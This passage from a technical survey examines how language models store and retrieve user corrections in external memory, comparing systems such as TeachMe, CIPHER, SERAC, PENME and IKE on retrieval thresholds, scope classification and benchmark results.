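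One participant's fact helped TeachMe on one question and hurt it on another. TeachMe had chosen "eggs" over "magnetic patterns" when asked what some birds use to find locations. With the stored sentence "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate", it answered correctly. The search also returned this sentence for a question about which creature uses gills to breathe. The sentence was irrelevant there, but it shifted the scores just enough for TeachMe to change its answer from salmon to penguins.

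This study is better evidence than the simulation that people can find and repair false beliefs, because nobody gave the participants the key facts. But we can infer little about ordinary use from its 17-point gain. The researchers chose questions that TeachMe mostly failed, so there were few right answers that an irrelevant fact could turn wrong, and each hidden question shared its key fact with one that the participants had just discussed. In a sample of the answers that became right, about 20% again rested on bad explanations.

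### Preferences that users show by editing

Many users never state a correction. They take what the model wrote, change it and move on. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treated these changes as feedback. Their general framework is called PRELUDE and their method within it CIPHER. If yₜ is the model's text in round t and yₜ′ is the user's edited version, the goal is to minimise the total

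c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, where cₜ = Δ(yₜ, yₜ′)

Here Δ is the number of tokens that the user had to insert, delete or replace. Accepting the text unchanged adds nothing to the total.

When a user substantially edits the output, CIPHER asks the frozen model to describe a preference that would explain the edit, such as a liking for bullet points. It stores this description under an embedding of the source document. For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions stored for the one or five most similar earlier documents, depending on the version. It has the model merge them if there are several and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it used.

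Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as both the writer and the simulated user. The user's preferences depended on the kind of document. Summaries had to use bullet points for Wikipedia pages, questions and answers for movie reviews, and the style of a young children's story for news articles. CIPHER received no label for the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a model that learned nothing. Every round used a new document, so the benefit extended to new cases, though these were always of the same few kinds.

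Putting the most similar past edits into the prompt also reduced editing on summaries, but by less than CIPHER did, and it used around 800,000 tokens over the run, compared with 300,000 for CIPHER and 150,000 for no learning. Inferring one preference from early edits and applying it to everything was worse than learning nothing, with about a third more editing on summaries. A preference that is right for Wikipedia pages does harm when applied to news articles, so the system has to learn where each preference applies as well as what it is. CIPHER only partly managed this. On summaries, its inferred preference was closest to the right one about half the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the user still had to edit about five times as much as when the model received the true preferences.

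People took part only in a small check on the summaries. Seven judges, recruited through the researchers' personal contacts, compared 15 pairs of texts, and a majority preferred CIPHER's version to the strongest rival's in 73% of the pairs. Three other people edited 20 texts to match preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, and 77% of those written from the true preferences. Nobody tested whether CIPHER could infer people's own preferences from edits they made for their own purposes.

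### From single corrections to written guidelines

CIPHER keeps a separate description for every document, but a system can also condense many corrections into a few rules. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, the model does this itself, using a folder of text files. Before it writes, it lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. After receiving feedback, it creates a file or revises an existing one. It is instructed to record general principles, so a complaint that the second paragraph lacked synesthetic language (language that mixes the senses) becomes a principle about describing colours as sounds and sounds as tastes. The system uses no embeddings, and a person can read or edit the files.

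The tests used 42 writing scenarios in five categories, including analysis, poetic prose and ethical reasoning by fixed principles. Tasks in the same category shared a marking scheme, which was given to the judge model but not to the writing model. The three models that matched self-criticism after two rounds of feedback did so on runs of three tasks from a single category. In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 12 tasks from different categories in random order. It finished with eight files and an average score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.52 without feedback.

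Criticising and rewriting typically doubles or triples the tokens used per task and must be repeated for each one. With the guideline files, the system needs the feedback only once and afterwards just reads the notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cost per task stayed much closer to that of a single draft.

The later tasks were new, but each category kept the same marking scheme throughout. This matches a common situation, such as an editor applying the same house style to every article. The scores rest on very few texts, because the 12-task comparison counted only the final tasks of each category. The same judge supplied the feedback and did the marking, so the model could improve by learning what that judge scores highly. The experiment included no human readers.

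Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, designed their test to measure whether corrections transfer to a new case. In each of 71 scenarios, an agent worked on one company and received corrections written by the researchers, such as a request to put the USD symbol next to amounts of money. The agent then did similar work for a different company. A GPT-4 judge measured compliance, the weighted share of requirements that the new work met. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, average compliance was 10% without a memory. Two systems built to remember facts, Mem0 and Zep, reached 12% and 15%. Retrieving raw extracts from the earlier sessions reached 55%. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's own system reached 95% by having a model rewrite the corrections as commands and adding each command at the point in the work where it applied.

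In some of the benchmark's cases, the right response to a correction was to leave the work unchanged. In one of these, the agent without a memory always succeeded. With raw extracts its compliance fell to 40%, and with three intermediate versions of the researchers' system it fell to zero. Only the final version avoided this drop. Since the same team wrote the corrections, the marking criteria and the winning system, the 95% is probably a favourable estimate. The final version also introduced several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

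Condensing feedback too much can make it less useful, though. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of agents that learn from records of their own work, reports that reducing the memory to a checklist removed most of its value, and that the right amount to keep depended on the model. Those agents had no user to correct them, which may explain part of the difference. A user's correction is already a short statement of what to do, while the record of a failed task contains details whose importance may become clear only later.

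Another option is to keep one summary and rewrite it after every error. In *LLM-as-RNN*, Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) had frozen models predict the main diagnosis at a patient's next hospital visit. After each prediction, the system could compare it with the true diagnosis and have the model revise the summary, replacing claims that had proved wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 named the right diagnosis first in 58% of cases when it rewrote its summary, 46% when it only added new summaries to old ones, and 33% when it saw only the latest visit. Lu and colleagues call the add-only version "MemPrompt", but it lacks the original MemPrompt's clarifications, stated understanding and search for a matching question. It also received no feedback on its errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rewriting. The corrections came from recorded diagnoses, not from users.

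### Memory systems tested on a wider range of tasks

Most of the experiments so far were run by the systems' own designers, on tasks that suit those systems. *MemoryBench* instead tested existing memory systems on 11 datasets, covering everyday, academic and legal tasks in English and Chinese. It used four-fifths of the tasks for training and the rest for testing. For most training tasks, Qwen3-32B simulated a user with a given background. This simulated user could see the reference answer or the marking criteria, and commented on the responses for up to three turns. The memory systems stored these conversations, and Qwen3-8B then used the systems to attempt the test tasks.

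The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest result on each dataset and 100 is the highest. The first three rows group the tasks by subject and the other four group them by length, so the same datasets appear in both parts. "Plain retrieval" searches past conversations by embedding, with no further processing. Mem0 was too slow to finish two of the groups.

| Tasks | No memory | Plain retrieval | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
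|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 65.2 | 65.8 | 62.4 | – | 58.9 |
| Academic | 71.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Legal | 46.4 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| Long input, short output | 40.9 | 46.6 | 43.0 | – | 37.1 |
| Short input, long output | 75.2 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| Long input, long output | 64.2 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 48.8 |
| Short input, short output | 73.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 74.5 |

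The three specialised systems beat the model without a memory in only 3 of 19 comparisons. These scores do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that systems with a memory are mostly better than the model without one. Plain retrieval did better, but its only large gain was on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Those include questions about long earlier conversations, where the memory also supplies material the model needs to answer. No kind of memory helped on tasks with long outputs.

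The simulated feedback helped Qwen3-8B improve when it retried the same question, but the benefit did not transfer to other questions. *MemoryBench* attributes this to systems that treat everything they store as facts to look up. A remark that a legal summary left out the length of the defendant's sentence is different, because it is guidance for writing the next summary. The specialised systems did beat simple word-based retrieval on LoCoMo, a dataset of questions about long conversations, which is the kind of task they were designed for.

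A later run of the same benchmark gave a similar result. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested four memory systems, including A-Mem and MemoryOS, with new simulated feedback. On average, all four scored below the model without a memory. They scored between 43.0 and 47.5 with Qwen3-8B, against 49.2 without a memory, and between 43.4 and 48.1 with Ministral3-14B, against 49.8. Plain retrieval came within half a point of the model without a memory in both cases. These are small models, and the guideline experiments suggest that a stronger one may make better use of the same memory. But those experiments also posed a much easier problem, because every later task in a category followed the standard that the feedback had described.

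Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, built a memory of failed attempts and successful repairs, with each repair confirmed by the benchmark's own check. Even with verified repairs, the memory was not reliably better on either of their two benchmarks than a simpler method that retrieved past experience without sorting it by type. The most consistent benefit came from experience with the same database layout. This fits the results from TeachMe and the guideline files, where new cases improved when they shared a fact or a standard with an old one.

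### How feedback from real users differs

Simulated users in these experiments always comment on the task, and they usually know what a good answer contains. *MemoryBench* tested whether their comments resemble human ones. Professional annotators wrote feedback for 200 tasks, and nine other people, mostly students, compared it with the simulated version. Overall, they judged the simulated comment more plausible 59% of the time, so a model can write feedback that reads like a person's. But unlike someone using a chatbot to finish a letter, the annotators had the task requirements and marking criteria in front of them, and their job was to write feedback.

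Li and colleagues compared the simulated comments in *MemoryBench* with WildFB, a collection of feedback from real conversations with chatbots. They had a model check whether the first comment on each task concerned the response, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. The comment met all four criteria in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. Different kinds of task could have caused part of the gap, but after the researchers matched the tasks, the figures were still 96.7% and 54.0%. Experiments with simulated users therefore rely on feedback that is usable almost twice as often as feedback from real users.

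Real comments also mix remarks that apply widely with others that don't. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who, in one message, corrects a factual error, asks for an analogy from the kitchen and requests an unrelated poem. The factual correction applies to any good answer to the question. The analogy is a preference that may apply only this time, and the poem is a new task. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B split the WildFB comments into such parts, it classed 19% of the parts as requirements for any valid answer, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as containing nothing to learn for the original task. A memory that saves the whole message under one key would retrieve the request for a poem along with the correction.

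## How does the system find the correction that fits a new question?

For their word questions, Madaan and colleagues used the simplest method, a nearest-neighbour search, which picks the key most similar to the new question. One key always scores highest, even when the memory contains nothing relevant, so the system needs a minimum similarity score, which they set at 0.9.

### Setting the threshold

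Suppose a memory holds one clarification, "I wanted a synonym", under the key "What is akin to fast?" The table gives invented similarity scores for five new questions.

| New question | Similarity to the key | Does the clarification apply? |
|---|---|---|
| What is akin to pretty? | 0.95 | Yes |
| What sounds akin to pretty? | 0.92 | No |
| What is like pretty? | 0.86 | Yes |
| What is the opposite of fast? | 0.81 | No |
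| Which word means much the same as pretty? | 0.72 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system attaches the clarification to the two highest-scoring questions. The clarification helps with one and misleads the model on the other, and the system misses two more questions that need it. Raising the threshold to 0.94 prevents the harmful match but still misses those two. Lowering it to 0.85 catches "What is like pretty?", and lowering it to 0.7 catches all three questions that need the clarification but also attaches it to the two that don't. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because "What sounds akin to pretty?" doesn't need the clarification but scores higher than two questions that do.

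The designer therefore has to decide which error is worse. If a misapplied correction counts as 2 units of harm and a missed one as 1, the total harm is 2 at a threshold of 0.94, 4 at 0.9, 3 at 0.85 and 4 at 0.7, so the strictest setting is best. With the weights reversed, the totals are 4, 5, 3 and 2, and the loosest setting is best. A user can repeat a correction that the system missed, but may never notice that an old correction has turned a right answer into a wrong one. This favours a strict threshold wherever the model is usually right unaided.

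### Situations that share a principle but few words

No threshold helps when the right correction scores lower than many irrelevant ones. This happened often in Madaan and colleagues' moral tasks, including the pair about the false time sheet and the lie to one's parents about studying. In another pair, Tom hates skating because he has no sense of balance, and Jordyn is trying to improve her soccer skills. The same feedback, about practising more when you want to improve, applies to both.

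Madaan and colleagues first tried to train an embedding that places two situations close together whenever their feedback is similar. They trained it to minimise this loss:

L(θ) = (cos(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θ(xⱼ)) − cos(fbᵢ, fbⱼ))²

Here f_θ is the embedding, xᵢ and xⱼ are two situations, and fbᵢ and fbⱼ are their respective feedback. If the feedback is identical, the second cosine is 1. If the embedding gave skating and soccer a similarity of 0.2, the loss would then be 0.64, and training would move their vectors closer together.

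The training was unstable, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to situations that have the same feedback but differ in almost every other way. The network has to learn from examples to connect such situations, and the more specific the feedback, the fewer examples of each kind.

The second method, GUD-IR, replaces the embedding of the situation with a sentence. It uses T5, a model that turns one text into another, trained to generate the feedback a user might give on a situation. For Jordyn, it might write "this is about training to get better at a sport". The system then searches the stored feedback for the entry closest to this draft. Both texts are short statements of a principle, so they are more likely to resemble each other than two stories are. The draft can be inaccurate as long as it is closer to the right entry than to the others. A developer can also read it to see why the system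 retrieved a particular entry.

With free-text feedback, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without a memory, 38.5% with a memory searched by ordinary sentence embeddings, and 45.2% with one searched by GUD-IR. Switching to GUD-IR added 6.7 points, more than the 4.1 points gained by adding a memory with ordinary search.

GUD-IR has to be trained on situations paired with suitable feedback. Madaan and colleagues had such pairs because their dataset came with a rule of thumb for every situation. A new service with an empty memory would have to collect them or pay people to write them. This training also makes the 6.7-point gain harder to interpret, because T5 learned about moral situations from examples that GPT-3 never received. Some of the gain may come from those examples rather than from the users' corrections. Testing GPT-3 with T5's draft placed directly in the prompt, and no memory, would show how much.

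### Searching by the old question or by the correction

For word questions, MemPrompt compares the new question with old questions, while GUD-IR compares a draft with the stored corrections. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested a similar choice for the facts in TeachMe. They used BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They indexed each fact by its own words, by the question that had prompted it, or by a mixture of the two. The table shows how often the right fact for a new question was among the top results.

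| Words used to index each fact | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 31.0% | 51.0% | 58.8% |
| The question that prompted it | 19.0% | 36.6% | 44.0% |
| That question and the fact | 22.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| The fact and every question it had helped answer | 10.6% | 19.4% | 25.6% |

Adding old questions to the index made retrieval worse, probably because most of their words are unrelated to the fact. "A magnet cannot attract copper" shares "magnet" and "copper" with a new question about a copper pan, and an old question about a penny only adds noise. Old questions do help with clarifications. "I wanted a synonym" shares no useful words with "What is akin to pretty?", but the old question does. The best text to index therefore depends on what kind of correction the system stores.

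TeachMe retrieves five facts per question, so even the best index missed the right one about half the time. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the wrong answers that remained after teaching. In 27, the memory contained the right fact but the search did not return it. In 12, the memory lacked the fact. In 6, the search succeeded but the model wrote a poor explanation for the right answer, and in 5 the model wrote a good explanation but scored a wrong answer higher. The search therefore caused 27 of the 38 failures in which the memory contained the right fact.

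### SERAC: learning where a correction applies

A high similarity score shows that two texts are alike, not that a correction applies. SERAC, the system that Mitchell and colleagues describe in their paper on memory-based editing, instead trains a network to judge whether an input falls within an edit's scope. It adds three components to a frozen base model:

- The edit memory is a list of edits in the user's words. An edit can be a question with its new answer, or a description such as "Topic: jazz. Sentiment: positive".
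- The scope classifier, g, takes an edit z and an input x and estimates the probability that x is within the scope of z.
- The counterfactual model, h, is a second, usually smaller language model that answers x on the assumption that z holds.

For each input, SERAC finds the edit z\* with the highest probability and calls that probability β. Its answer is then

f(x), the base model's own answer, if β < 0.5

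h(z\*, x), the counterfactual model's answer, if β ≥ 0.5

SERAC uses at most one edit per question, which keeps edits from interfering with each other but also prevents SERAC from combining two corrections, such as "pennies are made of copper" and "magnets don't attract copper." When an edit applies, the base model has no part in the answer. In the question-answering tests, the base model was T5-large, with 770 million weights, but the much smaller T5-small answered every question that the classifier marked as in scope.

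Mitchell and colleagues trained the two networks separately. The classifier minimises

ℓ(φ) = −E[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

where E is the average over the training edits, x_in is an input within the scope of z, and x_out is one outside it. If the classifier gives an in-scope input a probability of 0.9, that input adds only about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives 0.9 to an out-of-scope input, the loss rises by 2.3. The counterfactual model minimises

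ℓ(ψ) = −E[log p(y_in | z, x_in)]

which rewards it for giving a high probability to the right answer, y_in, when it reads the edit and the question together. This training requires a collection of edits, each with examples of inputs inside and outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues produced many of them automatically, for instance by translating a question into another language and back to get a rephrasing.

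In most of SERAC's tests, the classifier embedded the edit and the input separately and treated the negative squared distance between the two embeddings, −d², as the logarithm of the probability that the edit applied. The threshold stays at a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.69. Training adjusts the embeddings to suit this threshold, whereas MemPrompt's threshold was chosen to suit a fixed embedding.

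### How well SERAC worked

Mitchell and colleagues report edit success, the share of in-scope inputs that receive the right new answer, and drawdown, the share of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changes. A locality of 97% therefore corresponds to a drawdown of 0.03.

The four kinds of test apply ten edits at a time, except the last, which applies five. In QA, the in-scope questions are rephrasings and the out-of-scope questions are random. QA-hard adds in-scope questions that require reasoning from the edit and out-of-scope questions that closely resemble it. In fact-checking, an edit might state that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases by March 23, and the model should then accept that the state had fewer than 70 before March 24. In conversation, an edit gives a topic and an attitude, such as a positive one towards singing in the shower. Edit success in this test combines expressing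 the right attitude with staying on topic. Drawdown measures how far the model's output probabilities shift on other topics, so it can exceed 1.

Each cell below gives edit success, then drawdown.

| Method | QA | QA-hard | Fact-checking | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.601 / 0.002 | – |
| Stored-answer lookup | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.565 / 0.01 | – |
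| MEND (weight editing) | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.494 / 2.149 |
| ENN (weight editing) | 0.786 / 0.354 | 0.509 / 0.453 | 0.594 / 0.042 | 0.502 / 3.546 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.627 / 0.01 | 0.506 / 0 |
| SERAC | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.913 / 0.028 | 0.877 / 0.051 | 0.991 / 0 |

Stored-answer lookup finds the edit nearest to the question and repeats its answer word for word. It does nearly as well as SERAC on rephrased questions, where the stored answer is always right, but it fails on QA-hard, where the right answer often follows from the edit but differs from the stored one.

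The retrieve-and-prompt method is the most relevant to systems like MemPrompt. It uses the same scope classifier as SERAC but passes the retrieved edit and the question to the frozen base model. On QA, its edit success was 0.487, compared with 0.986 for SERAC. Both methods retrieve the same edits, so the difference comes from the model that receives them. SERAC's counterfactual model was trained to prefer a correction in its input, while the base model, T5-large, had only learned to answer questions from its weights. The result shows that finding the right correction is not enough, but we can't infer from it how a model trained to follow instructions would behave.

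Mitchell and colleagues also measured the classifier by itself. On QA-hard, it recognised 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions and 85.5% of the hard ones, and rejected 99.6% of the easy out-of-scope questions and 96.7% of the hard ones. Its main weakness there was missing questions that needed reasoning. In fact-checking it had the opposite problem, wrongly applying an edit to 29% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Such mistakes matter because the counterfactual model answered only 4% of hard QA questions correctly when the researchers gave it an edit that didn't apply.

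For fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues used a cross-attention classifier, which reads the edit and the input together and can compare them word by word. They found it especially useful for this task, possibly because many of the claims contain quantities. An embedding represents a sentence as a single list of numbers, which can't easily preserve the difference between "105,000 coronavirus deaths" and "111,000 coronavirus deaths" in otherwise identical sentences. With the smaller of the two networks they tried, switching from embeddings to cross-attention raised edit success from 0.921 to 0.983 on QA-hard and from 0.792 to 0.831 on fact-checking. Drawdown on fact-checking fell from 0.247 to 0.074. Using the larger network made relatively little difference.

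Cross-attention takes more computation because the network has to process every edit again for each new question, whereas a system can compute embeddings of its edits in advance. With ten edits in memory, cross-attention increased the time per fact-checking claim from 7 to 19 milliseconds. Search engines often use embeddings to find a shortlist and cross-attention to rank it.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested 75 simultaneous edits on QA. SERAC's performance barely changed, while MEND and ENN altered a larger share of out-of-scope answers than they fixed of in-scope ones. However, 75 edits is few for a service with many users. SERAC also worked equally well with T5 models of other sizes, without new training, because neither of its networks depends on the base model's weights.

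### Similar wording and different meaning

SERAC did much worse in a later test by Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. They applied 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7b using Counterfact, a dataset whose out-of-scope prompts closely resemble the edits. SERAC gave the new answer to 99.2% of the edited prompts and 65.1% of their rephrasings, but left only 37.2% of the out-of-scope answers unchanged. The original test used a different model, dataset and number of edits, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

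Rizwan and colleagues blame lexical bias for similar failures in methods that search a model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers much like embeddings. For example, the edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" is often closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the rephrasing "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In 500 test cases, the irrelevant prompt was closer than the rephrasing 46% of the time in the second layer of T5-small, 11% in that of Llama-2-7b and 10% in that of GPT2-XL. The bias was stronger in the middle layers.

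Their remedy, PENME, trains a small network that transforms the representations. For an edit and another prompt at distance d, the loss is

½ d², if the prompt is a rephrasing

½ max(0, m − d)², if it is irrelevant or belongs to another edit

The upper line pulls rephrasings towards the edit, and the lower one pushes other prompts away until they are at least a margin m from it. After training, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the rephrasing was in 6.4% of cases for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and none for Llama-2-7b. PENME gives each edit its own threshold, equal to the distance of its farthest known rephrasing plus a small allowance.

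With the same 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7b, PENME gave the new answer to 90.6% of the rephrasings and left 86.9% of the out-of-scope answers unchanged. GRACE, an earlier method with very strict thresholds, scored 0.2% and 99.7%. The 99.7% means little, because GRACE hardly ever applied an edit to anything but the original wording.

Training PENME requires example rephrasings and irrelevant prompts, which a user making a correction won't supply. Rizwan and colleagues therefore also trained its network once, on other Counterfact edits, and froze it. On new Counterfact edits, it handled 81.8% of the rephrasings and 87.1% of the out-of-scope prompts correctly. On zsRE, a different dataset, it handled 79.2% and 71.6%, compared with 96.6% and 98.7% when trained on zsRE itself. A general-purpose version would need broader training data.

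The easier zsRE dataset can make a retriever look better than it is, because its out-of-scope questions are unrelated to the edits. *Think and Recall* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports generalisation of 98.0% and locality of 99.95% after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B. Its method compares cosine similarities in several of the model's early layers, and a vote across those layers decides which edit to use. The keys represent the subject of each fact, such as "United States", so a question about another fact on the same subject might well trigger the edit. Unrelated questions don't test for this. Such a key also wouldn't suit "What is akin to pretty?", because the correction there has nothing to do with the subject, "pretty".

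Both methods need access to the model's internal representations, but lexical bias also affects ordinary embedding models that run separately from the language model. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that these embedding models favour short passages, passages with the relevant text near the start, and passages that repeat the query's exact words, sometimes over passages that contain the answer. The bias toward short texts may help corrections when they share a store with longer documents, but the bias toward exact wording makes rephrased questions harder to match.

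A user's factual correction often names an unlikely answer, since the expected one was wrong, and this can also make the correction harder to retrieve. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. All eight retrievers tested tended to rank a passage higher when it named an answer that the retriever itself treated as likely. If the store also contains an old document with the expected answer, this bias makes the search more likely to return that document.

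Better embedding models may depend less on wording. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested nine embedding models on searches for classical Arabic poems. When the queries described a poem in abstract terms, the more capable models relied less on shared words (a correlation of −0.73). Matching a false time sheet with a lie about studying is a similar problem. However, nine models is a small sample, and a second dataset did not show the same pattern.

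### When the question gives no sign of the correction

Some corrections apply to questions that they don't resemble in wording or meaning. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's example, a correction about the USD symbol should apply to a report on a company called Beta Inc., but nothing in a request for that report suggests currency formatting. In their system, a model labels each correction as format or content. The system gives the agent all the format rules before it starts work. It stores each content rule with the situation in which the mistake occurred, and searches again after every step for stored situations that resemble the agent's current work. A rule about scanning files can then appear just before the agent scans them.

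Another approach is to let the model write its own searches, but it may search for the wrong thing. In a case from *Context as an Environment* (2026), a user asked how to map out the route for a trip. Earlier in a very long history, the user had said that they wanted to avoid tolls. The model treated the request as being about mapping tools, and all six of its searches named tools. The searches returned the user's preference for Roadtrippers and Google Maps. The model recommended both and scored zero because it never mentioned tolls. A better embedding would not have helped, since none of the searches was about constraints on the route.

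If a program can test the result, a system can search loosely and then check each match. *COUNTERMEM* searches by a description of the earlier situation, then checks the new request against the correction's stored conditions. The "age >= 18" correction applies only if the request has an inclusive limit, such as "at least", and the database column has a suitable type. *COUNTERMEM* saves a correction only if a test shows that the correction improved the result by more than a set amount. *MIRA* (2026), which repairs database queries, applies a stored repair only when the current request, query and database provide evidence that the recorded error has happened again. Otherwise, the repair must not affect the output.

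These checks allow a looser threshold, because a false match no longer reaches the final answer automatically. They suit database queries, where the conditions are explicit and a program can inspect the data. There is no comparable test of whether someone who asks for a word "like" another wants a synonym.

### Could the prompt hold every correction?

GROW-PROMPT, the MemPrompt baseline that added recent corrections without searching for relevant ones, could use a prompt of at most 2,048 tokens. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. A thousand corrections of 30 tokens each would take up 30,000 tokens, so a designer could skip the search and put every correction in the prompt.

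Complete conversations need far more room. *RealCompanion* (2026) measured how far back in long real-world chat histories a system would have to look to answer questions that depend on memory. A window of 128,000 tokens contained everything needed for 45.3% of the questions, and one of 200,000 tokens for 56.7%. Covering all of them took close to a million tokens. This is a reason to store corrections separately from the conversations, even for a system that doesn't search them.

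Models can also do worse when the relevant text is present but surrounded by other material. In *M³Exam* (2026), leading models that handle text and images were less accurate when given a user's whole history than when given only the sessions that contained the answer. *ContextFact* (2026) reports the same result for questions that depend on several facts or on the order of events. But in both studies the researchers already knew which sessions to select, whereas a real retriever has to find them.

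Models often answer better when given the full history than when using a real memory system. In *BioMem* (2026), the full history led to better answers on 325 medical questions than any of four memory methods. One of these, A-Mem, gave perfect answers 5% of the time when it had retrieved none of the necessary entries, 57% when it had retrieved some and 89% when it had retrieved all. The three groups contained different questions, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference. Information can also be lost before any search. *ContextFact* tested seven memory systems by giving a model the entire contents of each. The model did worse on simple questions with every system than with the original conversations, partly because the systems had left out details when they wrote their entries. Storing the user's exact words avoids this loss.

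Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested a setup closer to a memory of corrections. Llama 3.1 8B read a text of about 6,000 tokens containing one outdated fact, plus 1 to 512 one-sentence updates, only one of which corrected that fact. Shepard counted only questions that the model answered correctly from an up-to-date text and wrongly from the outdated one. On questions that required combining two facts, the model answered correctly 34.1% of the time when given only the correcting update. With 512 updates, accuracy fell to 9.0% when the prompt included all of them and to 23.5% when a search selected the most relevant.

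The low scores seem to have come from the competing updates confusing the model. The search ranked the right update highest at every size, so retrieval had not failed. Replacing the other updates with the same amount of text that revised nothing lowered scores much less, so length was not the main problem. For questions about a single fact, though, the best way of including updates scored 16.7 points higher with 32 updates than with 1, and showed no clear change from 32 to 512. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that the need for selection depends on how much reasoning the question requires as well as on the size of the memory.

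Corrections that set rules for every answer compete in a different way, because the model has to follow all of them at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) found that models followed the first rules in a list almost without loss but followed later ones less well, with the loss growing by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's position doubled. This estimate is approximate because a rule can come late only in a long list. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's approach of always including every format rule would therefore work best with few rules. A system with hundreds would have to choose among them, even though they all apply to every answer.

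## Does the model follow a correction placed in its prompt?

Even with the right correction in its prompt, a model can ignore it and answer from its training, as T5-large often did in SERAC's retrieve-and-prompt baseline. It can also apply the correction to questions outside its scope. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) call these failures context-ignoring and context-overfitting in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* Reducing one often increases the other, because telling the model more forcefully to use the correction also makes it more likely to use it where it doesn't apply.

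### Demonstrations of when to change an answer

In-context knowledge editing changes a model's answers about a fact by stating the new fact in the prompt, often with worked examples. The best-known version is IKE, from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* Let f be the new fact, y\* its new answer, C the worked examples and x a question. P(y | x, f, C) is the probability that the frozen model answers y when its prompt contains the question, the fact and the examples. IKE has two aims:

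make P(y\* | x, f, C) as high as possible, if x is in scope

keep P(y | x, f, C) as close as possible to P(y | x), if x is out of scope

IKE trains nothing to achieve these aims and relies on the worked examples, which Zheng and colleagues call demonstrations. Each demonstration gives a new fact, then a prompt and its correct completion. There are three kinds:

- A copy demonstration repeats the wording of the new fact and ends with the new answer.
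- An update demonstration rewords the fact and also ends with the new answer.
- A retain demonstration asks about something else and ends with the original answer to that question.

Here is a shortened prompt in this format. The first three lines are invented demonstrations, one of each kind, and the last is an edit from the Counterfact dataset.

> New Fact: The mother tongue of Claude Monet is Greek. Prompt: The mother tongue of Claude Monet is Greek.
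>
> New Fact: The mother tongue of Édith Piaf is Russian. Prompt: Édith Piaf grew up speaking Russian.
>
> New Fact: The mother tongue of Marcel Proust is Dutch. Prompt: The native language of Victor Hugo is French.
>
> New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. Prompt: The native language of Montesquieu is

The new facts are deliberately false, so the model can't have learned them in training. The right answer is "French" because the edit concerns only Darrieux, and the line about Proust and Hugo is an example of a similar case. If the last prompt had been a reworded question about Darrieux, the right answer would have been "English", as in the line about Piaf.

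A full IKE prompt has 32 demonstrations: 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain. To choose them, IKE embeds the new fact together with its old and new answers, then takes the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from a large collection of other edits embedded the same way. The rephrasings and unrelated questions come from this collection, so a user only has to supply the correction. But someone has to build the collection, and it must contain facts similar to the ones users correct.

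### What demonstrations add to the bare fact

Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on 2,000 Counterfact edits, each replacing a true answer with a false one. The out-of-scope prompts are difficult because their correct answer is the same as the edit's original answer. For example, one edit changes Darrieux's native language from French, and an out-of-scope prompt is about Montesquieu, whose native language is also French. The table compares IKE with stating only the new fact and with methods that change weights. Efficacy is the score on the edited prompts.

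| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND (weight editing) | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME (weight editing) | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
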